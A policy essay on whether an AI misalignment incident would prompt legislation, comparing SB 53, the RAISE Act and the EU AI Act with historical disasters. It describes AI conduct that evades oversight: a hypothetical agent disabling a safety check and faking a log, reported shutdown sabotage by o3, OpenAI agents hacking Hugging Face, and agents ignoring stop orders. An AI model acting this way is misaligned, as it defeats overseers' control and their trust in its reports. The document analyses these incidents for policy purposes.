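The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't give these providers a deadline in days, but the code of practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for both serious incidents and serious cybersecurity breaches. Its examples of such breaches include a model that copies its own weights out of the company.

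| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes; the code binds only its signatories |
| Reportable incident | Four categories, three of which require harm | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
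| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if life is at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if life is at risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
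| Does the report become public? | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No duty to publish it |
| Does loss of control count without injury? | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself; a model that copies out its own weights may count under the code |
| Does deceiving the developer count without injury? | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition | Not by itself |

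### The disabled safety check under each law

In California, the company's duty to report depends first on whether the agent hid what it did. If the agent switched the check off openly, it deceived nobody, and the company has nothing to report. If it also wrote in the log that the check was still running, that looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. This happened during ordinary work, so the incident would meet two parts of the fourth category.

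The company must still decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It could argue that faking a log to finish some software tests sooner demonstrates no such risk. A more cautious company might reason that a model willing to fake a log in a minor task would also do so when the stakes are high. Both readings are defensible, and the company chooses between them first. If it decides not to report the episode, officials will not know there was a decision to review.

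If the company decides that the incident counts, it must tell the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, within 15 days of the engineer's discovery, which is 17 days after the agent acted. From January 2027 it would also have to tell the New York office within 72 hours if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state. It would probably have no incident to report in the European Union, because none of the listed harms has occurred. A company that has signed the code might have to revise the model's safety report, which it gives to the AI Office, but only if the episode undermined the case that the model's risks were acceptable.

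There would be no duty to report if the agent instead worked at a bank that pays the developer for access to the model. The bank isn't a frontier developer, so SB 53 doesn't require it to report. The developer wouldn't have to report either, because the fourth category covers only deception of the developer, and the agent deceived the bank. The developer may never hear about the incident. There is also no duty if the developer trained the model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, though the law still encourages a report.

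California's definition was tested in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is one official's reading, not a court's. But if an agent can break into another company's servers without triggering the duty to report, the disabled safety check is unlikely to trigger it.

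The definition may well widen. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to toughen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024 and sign this narrower one (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

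### Who sees a report

Even when a company files a report, few people may see it. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. The legal site Counsel Stack reproduces California's reporting section, which lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send a report to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. Otherwise legislators get a yearly summary without company names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, so they might not read about an incident from early January until almost a year later.

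Every three months, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES also describes this duty on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. A conscientious company might mention the disabled check in its summary, but these summaries are confidential too.

Companies probably report incidents more freely when their reports stay confidential. However, a confidential report can't be a focusing event, because the public doesn't hear of it when officials do. It may prompt one agency to act quietly, but it gives advocates nothing to cite at a hearing.

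### Other ways for officials to find out

A company can disclose an incident voluntarily. OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face attack and later released six more reports of odd behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Voluntary disclosure can reveal cases that no law covers, but the company chooses which cases to disclose, when to disclose them and how to describe them. It can also put a warning deep in a technical document that few officials will read.

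Outside evaluators are less likely to play down what they find, but they mostly see what a developer lets them see. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the extent to which outsiders took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to involve any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. Some researchers test models without a developer's invitation. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Officials can learn about a model's dangerous tendencies from such experiments, but not about a particular incident inside a company.

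An employee could reveal this, but California protects only some of those who do. It protects a "covered employee", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Legislators removed contractors from the protection shortly before the bill passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the late amendments weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

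The engineer who found the disabled check could easily fall outside these rules. Someone who maintains test servers may not count as a covered employee. If the company did not have to report the incident, the engineer had no reporting violation to expose, and it would be hard to call one disabled check a specific danger to public safety. A narrow reporting duty therefore also narrows whistleblower protection. The whistleblower chapter's definition of a critical safety incident, which FindLaw reproduces, is slightly broader. It covers models below the computing threshold and property damage after the theft of weights, but loss of control still counts only if it causes death or injury.

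Victims need no special protection to speak, and they have good reason to complain. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. An outside victim probably does more to bring an incident to officials' notice than any reporting law now in force, but the disabled safety check has no victim. Even when there is a victim, they may not know that an AI system was responsible, and could report the break-in to the police as the work of an ordinary hacker.

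Once one incident is public, officials can demand records of others. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state says OpenAI had acknowledged 80 incidents involving lost control of its models (Talk Fuse, *California sues OpenAI over alleged safety failures and seeks reforms*, 2026). If that figure is right, the public incident was a small part of the total. But a prosecutor has to suspect something before issuing a subpoena, so officials must first learn of an incident some other way.

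### What incident databases miss

Researchers and officials often use the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that began in November 2020, to learn how frequently AI goes wrong. Hoffmann (2025) reported in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the database held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since the start of 2025. The database accepts near misses as well as harm, so in principle it could include the disabled check.

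In practice a journalist would have to write about the incident first. The database relies on press reports, and Hoffmann warns that it therefore contains too many incidents that are striking or that fit a current debate. It probably contains too few of the less striking ones. An incident known only to one engineering team would not appear in it.

Misalignment is also hard to find among the cases the database does include. Hoffmann sorts them by six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a system in the wrong setting. An agent that pursued an aim of its own would most naturally go under AI failures, along with faulty code and biased software. Outsiders often can't tell which model was involved, let alone read its logs. An official who used this database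 to estimate how often misalignment occurs would almost certainly underestimate it.

### No agreed threshold for a government response

An official who did receive the company's report would still have to decide whether to act on it. A RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that governments and companies lacked a common framework for analysing such incidents, and that experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs were best. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition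 of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also advises governments to consider mandatory reporting and to set up disclosure channels and safeguards for whistleblowers.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, tried to supply the thresholds. It had run two simulated crises, which showed a gap in policymakers' understanding of loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and define warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

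The disabled safety check shows how hard the scale would be to apply. An isolated incident in real use belongs at level 2. If the agent also faked the log, it arguably showed two indicators, deception and self-preserving behaviour (which in this scheme includes evading oversight). Two indicators in one system point to level 3. But "evidence of strategic concealment" is one of the criteria for level 4, and it is unclear from the wording whether one criterion is enough. In the institute's interview, Ritika Verma offers a simpler test, that level 4 begins where people may no longer be able to reverse the situation. The engineer reversed this one by switching the check back on, so by that test the incident is at level 3 or below.

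The scale resembles a terrorism threat level more than a rule for single incidents. It doesn't assign specific actions to specific officials, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave concrete measures to later publications. But the scale would give the official in the Office of Emergency Services some basis for ranking the report, and SB 53 provides none.

A much wider definition has been before Congress since September 2025, when senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system that acts contrary to human instruction, subverts oversight or alters safety constraints without authorisation. The disabled safety check would qualify even without the faked log. Read literally, the definition would also cover a chatbot that ignored a request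 to keep its answer short. A reporting duty based on it could bring officials thousands of trivial cases a day, with the agent that switched off its safety check mixed in among them.

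## Second question: would it hold attention?

Once officials know of an incident, it has to stay on their minds long enough for someone to draft a bill, hold hearings and win votes. Few events hold attention that long. Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* examined 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The American networks' evening news covered about one in ten, and 85% of those appeared on just one day.

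### Deaths, distance and suddenness

Eisensee and Strömberg compared news archives with records of which disasters received help from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. They found that more deaths brought more coverage, but not in proportion. A disaster with ten times as many deaths was about ten percentage points more likely to be covered, while one with ten times as many people injured, homeless or in need of help was only three points more likely.

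For the same chance of coverage, an African disaster had to kill about 45 times as many people as a similar European one. This figure combines the effects of distance and of who the victims were, which the study can't separate. American viewers may care less about distant places or people who seem unlike them, or the networks may have had fewer reporters in Africa. On the same day in May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people and a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm.

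The evidence on suddenness is less direct. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but under 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Almost 39,000 people had to die in a food shortage to get as much coverage as one death from a volcano. Andrew Natsios, who later ran the American aid agency, thought slow disasters gave reporters "fewer spectacular events" to cover. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 123 countries. Foreign coverage rose with deaths and favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. But a flood can arrive as suddenly as a wildfire, so suddenness can't be the whole explanation.

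### Competing news

Serious disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that coverage influences officials. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used the Olympic Games and the number of minutes the networks gave to their top three stories each day, which affected coverage of a disaster but had nothing to do with its victims' needs. Disasters were less likely to receive coverage or relief when there was a lot of other news.

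They expressed the effect in deaths. In their estimates, each extra minute given to the top three stories (averaged over the 40 days after a disaster) cut the chance of relief by 0.0078. Each increase of one in the natural logarithm of deaths raised it by 0.0442. The average ranged from 4.42 minutes in the quietest period to 14.19 in the busiest, so the ratio of deaths that would give two disasters the same chance of relief is:

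$$\frac{\text{deaths in the busiest period}}{\text{deaths in the quietest period}} = \exp\left(\frac{0.0078 \times (14.19 - 4.42)}{0.0442}\right) \approx 5.6$$

A disaster in the busiest period therefore had to kill almost six times as many people. Coverage mattered most for middling disasters, which reach the news only when little else is happening. For these, it raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because officials would help after the worst ones and ignore many of the smallest with or without coverage.

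Most AI incidents so far would count as middling at best, so their timing could matter a lot. An escaped agent that did modest damage might lead the news in a quiet week in May but go unnoticed during an election. But one evening's coverage is unlikely to be enough to pass a law, which takes months and hundreds of votes, whereas an ambassador could approve the first $25,000 of disaster relief alone and within days.

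### Images and novelty

The argument that images matter rests mainly on comparisons between famous events. Birkland's *After Disaster* credits the visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation, while Three Mile Island brought less concrete results. This suggests that images helped, but nuclear politics was already highly polarised, and we can't tell from two cases how much the pictures contributed. If images do matter, misalignment is at a disadvantage, because the evidence of it is usually a log file.

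Novelty should do more to help AI hold attention. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards. Two qualities explained much of the pattern in the ratings: how much dread a hazard caused, and how new and poorly understood it seemed. Slovic also argued that accidents work as signals. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families because everybody understands trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. An AI agent that refuses to shut down could alarm people in the same way without hurting anyone. But the surveys measured how people viewed risk, not how long newspapers or legislators stayed interested.

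| Feature | Best evidence | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths | Eisensee and Strömberg; Fetzer and Garg | Measured, in two large datasets |
| Nearness and identity of victims | Eisensee and Strömberg | Measured together, never separated |
| Suddenness | Differences between kinds of disaster | Indirect |
| Little competing news | Eisensee and Strömberg | Measured, with a good case that it is a cause |
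| Images | Comparisons of single events | Mostly asserted |
| Novelty | Slovic's surveys | Measured for fear, not for lasting attention |
| Repetition | Case histories, and one short-term measurement | Weak, and it points both ways |

Many people expect that if one AI incident fades from the news, a second will convince officials. Birkland has become more careful about this kind of prediction. He now considers his early theory of focusing events too mechanical, and thinks their effects depend much more on circumstances than he had suggested. Chemicals, aviation and finance each offer a well-known pair of events to test whether a second event convinces officials.

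### Bhopal and Institute

In the early hours of 3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The gas killed at least 2,000 people at the time. *Lessons of Bhopal*, from the Center for Effective Government, cites an Amnesty International report that put later deaths at 15,000.

American politicians reacted within weeks. In January 1985 Representative Henry Waxman publicised an internal company memo that warned of a "runaway reaction" at a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils* reported. Congress also had a suitable bill at hand, because it needed to renew the taxing powers in Superfund, the 1980 law that pays for cleaning up hazardous waste, before they expired on 30 September 1985.

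By July the renewal bills already contained "right-to-know" provisions. According to *CERCLA Amendments* (Want, 1985), a House subcommittee's version required companies to file safety data on their hazardous chemicals with state and local officials, who would make it public. The Senate's version also required detailed information on emissions. *Congress in 1985* (Leonhart, 1986) describes the Senate bill's right-to-know and emergency planning provisions as reactions to Bhopal.

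On 11 August 1985 a cloud of aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient, leaked from the Institute plant. It killed nobody but sent more than 130 people to hospital. Company officials didn't tell local authorities because they thought the gas would stay on the site, according to *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf, 1996). The Senate passed its bill on 26 September and the House followed on 10 December. That day the House also voted 212 to 211 to make companies report significant emissions of cancer-causing and other extremely hazardous chemicals, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1985 Scorecard Vote*. The law took effect when President Reagan signed it on 17 October 1986.

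The leak at Institute can't have put right-to-know on the agenda, because Bhopal had already done so. Its most likely contribution was to make Americans feel that the danger applied to them. Cristine Russell, a journalist, wrote that the leak fuelled concern about whether a major accident could happen in the United States. The House vote was decided by a majority of one, so the leak could easily have changed the result, but so could anything else that changed a single member's mind. The Environmental Protection Agency's *25 Years of EPCRA* credits both leaks. Wolf gives more credit to Bhopal and to a grassroots movement that had already won many state and local laws.

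Union Carbide blamed Bhopal on sabotage. It first suggested this in a filing to an Indian inquiry in the spring of 1985, and by the end of the year its chairman, Warren Anderson, was telling employees that a deliberate act was "the only plausible explanation". The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* sets out the argument. The company said that the reaction needed at least 120 gallons of water, and that this much could have entered a sealed tank only if somebody put it there. Indian investigators replied that far less water would have been enough, and that workers might have left a hose running nearby. The company had a financial reason to promote its theory, since a New York judge was about to hear arguments on whether billions of dollars in claims belonged in American or Indian courts.

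The cause of the Bhopal leak is still in dispute. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, reviews four theories and calls the evidence for sabotage circumstantial. But the plant's refrigeration, gas scrubber and flare tower were all not working that night, and any of them could have reduced or prevented the disaster however the water got into the tank. The sabotage claim doesn't seem to have slowed Congress much. People living beside a chemical plant need to know what is in its tanks whether a saboteur or a faulty valve causes a leak. The leak at Institute also made it harder to treat Bhopal as the work of one bad employee.

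### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. At the time, Congress was moving towards lighter regulation. Earlier that month it had passed a law requiring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to speed up the certification of new aircraft, partly by making full use of its power to delegate the work to manufacturers.

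The FAA responded with a directive to airlines on 7 November and completed a risk analysis on 3 December. The analysis projected 15.4 more fatal accidents over about 45 years in an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the problem, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA reached this figure even though it assumed that 99 of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds.

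The agency kept the analysis private and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended that decision by saying the agency had thought the directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported. The public learned of the estimate only at a House hearing in December 2019.

By then a second 737 MAX had crashed. The Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019 killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft first, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

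The second crash was also strong evidence that the FAA had underestimated the danger. Its forecast works out at roughly 15.4 accidents in 4,800 × 45, or 216,000, aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying in the 132 days between the crashes, which comes to at most about 145 aircraft-years. The FAA's own figures therefore implied only about a 1% chance of another fatal crash in that period:

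$$\frac{15.4}{216{,}000} \times 145 \approx 0.01$$

The calculation is rough, since airlines would not have flown all 4,800 aircraft for the full 45 years, but a more realistic figure would still be very low. People could plausibly blame the first crash on the pilots or the airline's maintenance, but that explanation was much harder to believe after a second crash less than five months later.

During the grounding, Congress's attention moved from speeding up certification to making it safer, according to Elias's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months. A bill followed in September 2020, and the House passed it by voice vote on 17 November (AIN, *House Clears Aircraft Certification Reform Act*, 2020). President Trump signed the final version on 27 December 2020 as part of a much larger spending act. The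 reforms tightened oversight of manufacturers and repealed two provisions of the 2018 law.

Both crashes happened far from Washington, so under the pattern that Eisensee and Strömberg found, they should have had trouble getting attention there. But an American company had built the aircraft, an American agency had approved it, and American airlines were flying it. For a legislator, how close an event seems probably depends on who is responsible and who might be harmed next, as well as on distance. The 20-month grounding also kept officials involved, because airlines had aircraft they couldn't use and the FAA had to decide when those aircraft could fly again.

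### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, after it emerged that its accounts hid large debts and inflated its profits. Its shares had fallen from about $90 to less than $1 in little over a year, and thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings.

Enron alone put accounting reform on the government agenda. Congressional committees held many hearings, and on 24 April 2002 the House passed a fairly mild bill by Representative Michael Oxley. On 18 June the Senate Banking Committee approved a tougher bill by Senator Paul Sarbanes, by 17 votes to 4. Accounting firms and several leading Republicans opposed the Sarbanes bill, and its chances of becoming law were uncertain.

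A week later, on 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had wrongly treated $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 on 15 July. WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history on 21 July. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, 35 days after WorldCom's announcement. The law created a new board to oversee auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts.

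Of the three pairs, this is the clearest case of a second event breaking a deadlock, but other factors besides the WorldCom scandal helped break it. Since Enron's collapse, scandals had come out at Global Crossing, Adelphia and Tyco, and a jury had convicted Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both Enron and WorldCom, of obstructing justice. Share prices were also falling, and congressional elections were four months away.

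### How much the second event added

| | Bhopal, then Institute | Lion Air, then Ethiopian Airlines | Enron, then WorldCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between events | 8 months | Just over 4 months | Almost 7 months |
| Harm in the first | At least 2,000 deaths | 189 deaths | Bankruptcy, with heavy losses to employees and investors |
| Harm in the second | No deaths; more than 130 people in hospital | 157 deaths | $3.8 billion accounting fraud, then a larger bankruptcy |
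| Legislation between them | Right-to-know provisions already in both chambers' bills | No reform under way; a new law pointed the other way | A mild bill through the House; a tougher one out of committee in the Senate |
| Time from second event to law | 14 months | 21 months | 35 days |

Aviation best fits the claim that a second event does what the first did not, since Congress turned towards stricter certification only after the Ethiopian crash. WorldCom helped pass a bill that Enron had prompted. Institute may have strengthened provisions that Bhopal had prompted, but the evidence is thin. Across the three cases, the law came fastest where a bill was already finished and slowest where nobody had started one, which fits Kingdon's account that proposals need to be ready before the policy window opens.

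These pairs are famous because laws followed, so they can't show how often a second event leads to a law. Mass shootings in the United States are a counterexample, since they have recurred for decades and most have led to no federal law. *Mass Murder and the Mass Media* (Schildkraut, 2016) reports that news coverage of a shooting typically lasts days, or weeks in extreme cases.

### The near miss at Long-Term Capital Management

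Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. At the start of 1998 it had less than $5 billion of its own capital and had borrowed enough to hold about $125 billion of assets. It also held derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of more than $1 trillion. After Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August, the fund's bets failed at the same time, and it lost more than $4 billion in a few months.

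Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that the fund's sudden collapse would spread to the banks on the other side of those contracts. On 23 September they brought its main creditors together, and 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion. The fund closed in an orderly way, the firms got their money back, and taxpayers paid nothing.

Officials were already discussing a proposal to regulate derivatives. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked publicly whether privately traded derivatives needed more oversight. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission all objected. The near collapse seemed to support Born's concern, but in October, within a month of the rescue, Congress temporarily barred the commission from writing new rules on these contracts. In 1999 a group of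 senior regulators recommended better disclosure by hedge funds, and later advised Congress to keep most private derivatives outside the commission's authority. Congress did so in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act.

Banks had wanted legal certainty for these contracts for years, and large interests supported them, so the near miss didn't cause the law of 2000. But it didn't stop the law either, even though officials knew all about the episode and had feared a wider crisis. The losers were mostly rich investors and banks, ordinary people never felt any danger, and the rescue could be cited as proof that private firms could solve their own problems. Only the financial crisis of 2008, in which derivatives nearly ruined the insurer AIG, brought most of this market under regulation.

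Some near misses hold attention. Three Mile Island and the Cuban missile crisis both led to action, but Three Mile Island had frightened the public and the missile crisis had frightened the leaders who could act. An AI incident that engineers contained before anyone outside noticed would be much more like the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, even if it badly frightened the engineers.

### When repetition dulls attention

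Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. A person who moves next to a railway soon stops noticing the trains. Reporters and officials may similarly respond less to repeated small failures, because they learn less from each new one and because some office has learned to deal with them.

Chemical accidents before Bhopal may be an example. *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents* (Montgomery, 1986) describes an EPA study of 6,928 sudden releases of toxic chemicals in the United States over about five years, or almost four a day. The releases killed 138 people, but Congress passed no general law on such accidents. The leak at Institute killed nobody but got national attention, largely because the same company's gas had killed thousands of people in Bhopal eight months earlier. The EPA study didn't track news coverage, so it can't show whether attention fell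 over time or was low from the start.

In the one direct measurement, Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" and found the opposite, at least in the short run. A disaster was about 7% more likely to be in the news if the networks had covered one of the same kind on another continent within the previous three days. One earthquake seems to make the next more interesting for a while, but three days is too short to show much about what happens after a year of them.

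The two patterns seem to differ in whether the new event disproves the reassurance that people accepted after the last one. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA thought its directive had made the aircraft safe enough, and the Ethiopian crash showed otherwise. People could treat Enron as a single crooked company until WorldCom turned out to be another. A routine chemical spill disproves nothing, because people already expect a few spills and expect the fire service to handle them. In the successful pairs, the second event also came within eight months of the first, while people still remembered it. This explanation fits the cases, but nobody has tested it on events chosen in advance.

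Suppose an AI agent at one company ignores an order to stop and deletes a customer's data, and the company announces that it has fixed the fault. If an agent from the same company does the same thing to a hospital four months later, the announcement looks foolish and the story gets more coverage. Now suppose several companies publish monthly lists of agents that ignored orders, each with a note that no harm resulted. By the tenth list, few reporters would read it, and officials might come to see disobedient agents as a normal cost of the technology. More openness about small incidents could make it harder for a serious one to stand out, although without the lists officials might not know about the small incidents at all.

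So forecasters shouldn't apply the 5% starting estimate equally to every incident. The estimate should be well above 5% for an incident that discredits the official response to an earlier one, particularly if a bill is already in committee. It should be well below 5% for a tenth harmless incident of a familiar kind.

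## Third question: would misalignment be blamed, or misuse?

An incident can hold attention for months without putting misalignment on the agenda. If officials blame a hacker, a careless customer or a lax security team for the harm, they will spend those months on that problem instead.

### Causal stories

A causal story is the accepted account of what caused a harm, and so of who must fix it. The political scientist Deborah Stone set out the idea in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). She argued that people tolerate a bad condition as long as they think of it as fate, and that it becomes a matter for government once somebody persuades them that humans caused it and could stop it.

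Stone sorted causal stories by whether somebody guided the action and whether somebody intended the result:

| | Somebody intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody guided the action | Intention: an assault, or a conspiracy that works | Inadvertence: carelessness, or a side effect nobody foresaw |
| Nobody guided the action | Mechanical cause: a machine, or a person acting like one, carries out somebody else's will | Accident: an earthquake, or "machines that run amok" |

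Mechanical cause is the least familiar of the four. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of an open textbook on public administration, quotes Stone's definition of the term, which covers things that have no will of their own but are "designed, programmed, or trained ..." to have certain effects. The chapter also uses the term for mechanical errors, such as Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. Someone sent the alert by mistake, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

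In Stone's scheme, misuse of AI is a story of intention, in which a person intends the harm and the AI system is only the tool. Misalignment is much harder to classify. An agent that evades its overseers seems to guide its own actions, but Stone made the scheme for human intentions and classed machines that run amok as accidents. That classification works against an issue, because nobody is responsible for an accident and so nobody has to change anything.

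Stone observed that people accused of causing a harm try to present it as an accident. Their accusers try to show that it was intentional, or careless if they can't prove intent. An AI company might say that its model behaved unexpectedly, and its critics would answer that researchers had warned of this behaviour. To put misalignment on the government agenda, the critics have to show both that the model acted against its instructions and that its makers could have prevented it. If they show only the first, officials may treat the incident as a freak event.

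### How officials and companies compete to define a crisis

In *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell studied these arguments in 15 crises. In their account, each side tries to establish how serious an event was and whether its cause came from inside or outside the system. An outside cause protects the people in charge, who otherwise risk losing their jobs, their policies or both.

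They found three typical positions, all easy to imagine after an AI incident. Some people would deny that there was a crisis, saying that an agent did something odd and engineers stopped it. Others would accept that the event was serious but see it as an attack on a sound system, and would want AI companies to be better defended against criminals. A third group would see it as proof that the system is unsound and use it to argue for rules on how companies train and test their models.

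Most of this research is about politicians, who often lack an AI company's advantage of knowing what happened before anyone else. But giving the first account is risky if the evidence later contradicts it. After bombs killed more than 190 people on Madrid trains on 11 March 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque group ETA, and kept blaming it as evidence mounted against Islamist militants. The governing party lost the general election three days after the attack, and many observers thought the false account had contributed to the defeat.

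### Columbine: one shooting, several explanations

On 20 April 1999, two students at Columbine High School in Colorado shot dead 12 other students and a teacher. People blamed easy access to guns, violent entertainment and poor school security, among other things. *Guns, Hollywood, and School Safety* (Lawrence and Birkland, 2004) compared how the news media and Congress dealt with these explanations. Both discussed gun control, but they differed substantially on the other explanations. They differed more when prominent politicians steered reporters towards subjects that had little to do with the bills before Congress.

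A Senate hearing that spring shows how this can happen. Education Week (1999) reported that Senator Sam Brownback expressed outrage at violent films, music, video games and websites, but was cautious about federal action and said, "This is not a legislative hearing." People who read only about his outrage would probably have thought Congress was about to act against Hollywood.

Agreement between the media and Congress wasn't enough to produce a law either. In May 1999 Vice President Gore broke a tie in the Senate to pass background checks on more sales at gun shows, but the measure never got through the House. Colorado's voters extended the checks in their own state by ballot initiative (Kerr 2018, *Columbine School Shooting*). *Media framing and policy change after Columbine* (Birkland and Lawrence 2009) found that the shooting had received far more coverage than any other episode of school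 violence, yet had only a limited effect on public opinion and policy.

So to judge which causal story is winning, a forecaster should give more weight to bills than to what politicians say on television. Senators might denounce rogue AI at a hearing while the only bill advancing deals with fraud. *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution* (Haider-Markel and Joslyn 2001) argues that the outcome of a political debate depends on which interpretation comes to dominate. As Columbine showed, one interpretation can dominate the news while another dominates the legislature.

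### TWA Flight 800: a suspected bomb

TWA Flight 800 exploded on 17 July 1996 shortly after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile, and the FBI began a criminal investigation alongside the accident investigation. Eight days after the crash, President Clinton ordered stricter searches of aircraft and hand luggage and asked Vice President Gore to lead a commission on aviation safety and security. By mid-October, Congress had funded bomb detectors and passed a law with new security measures. The FBI ended its active investigation in November 1997, having found no evidence of a crime.

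Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that vapour in the centre fuel tank had exploded. The FAA did not require airlines to make that vapour less flammable until July 2008, 12 years after the crash. The hunt for a bomber may have delayed this remedy.

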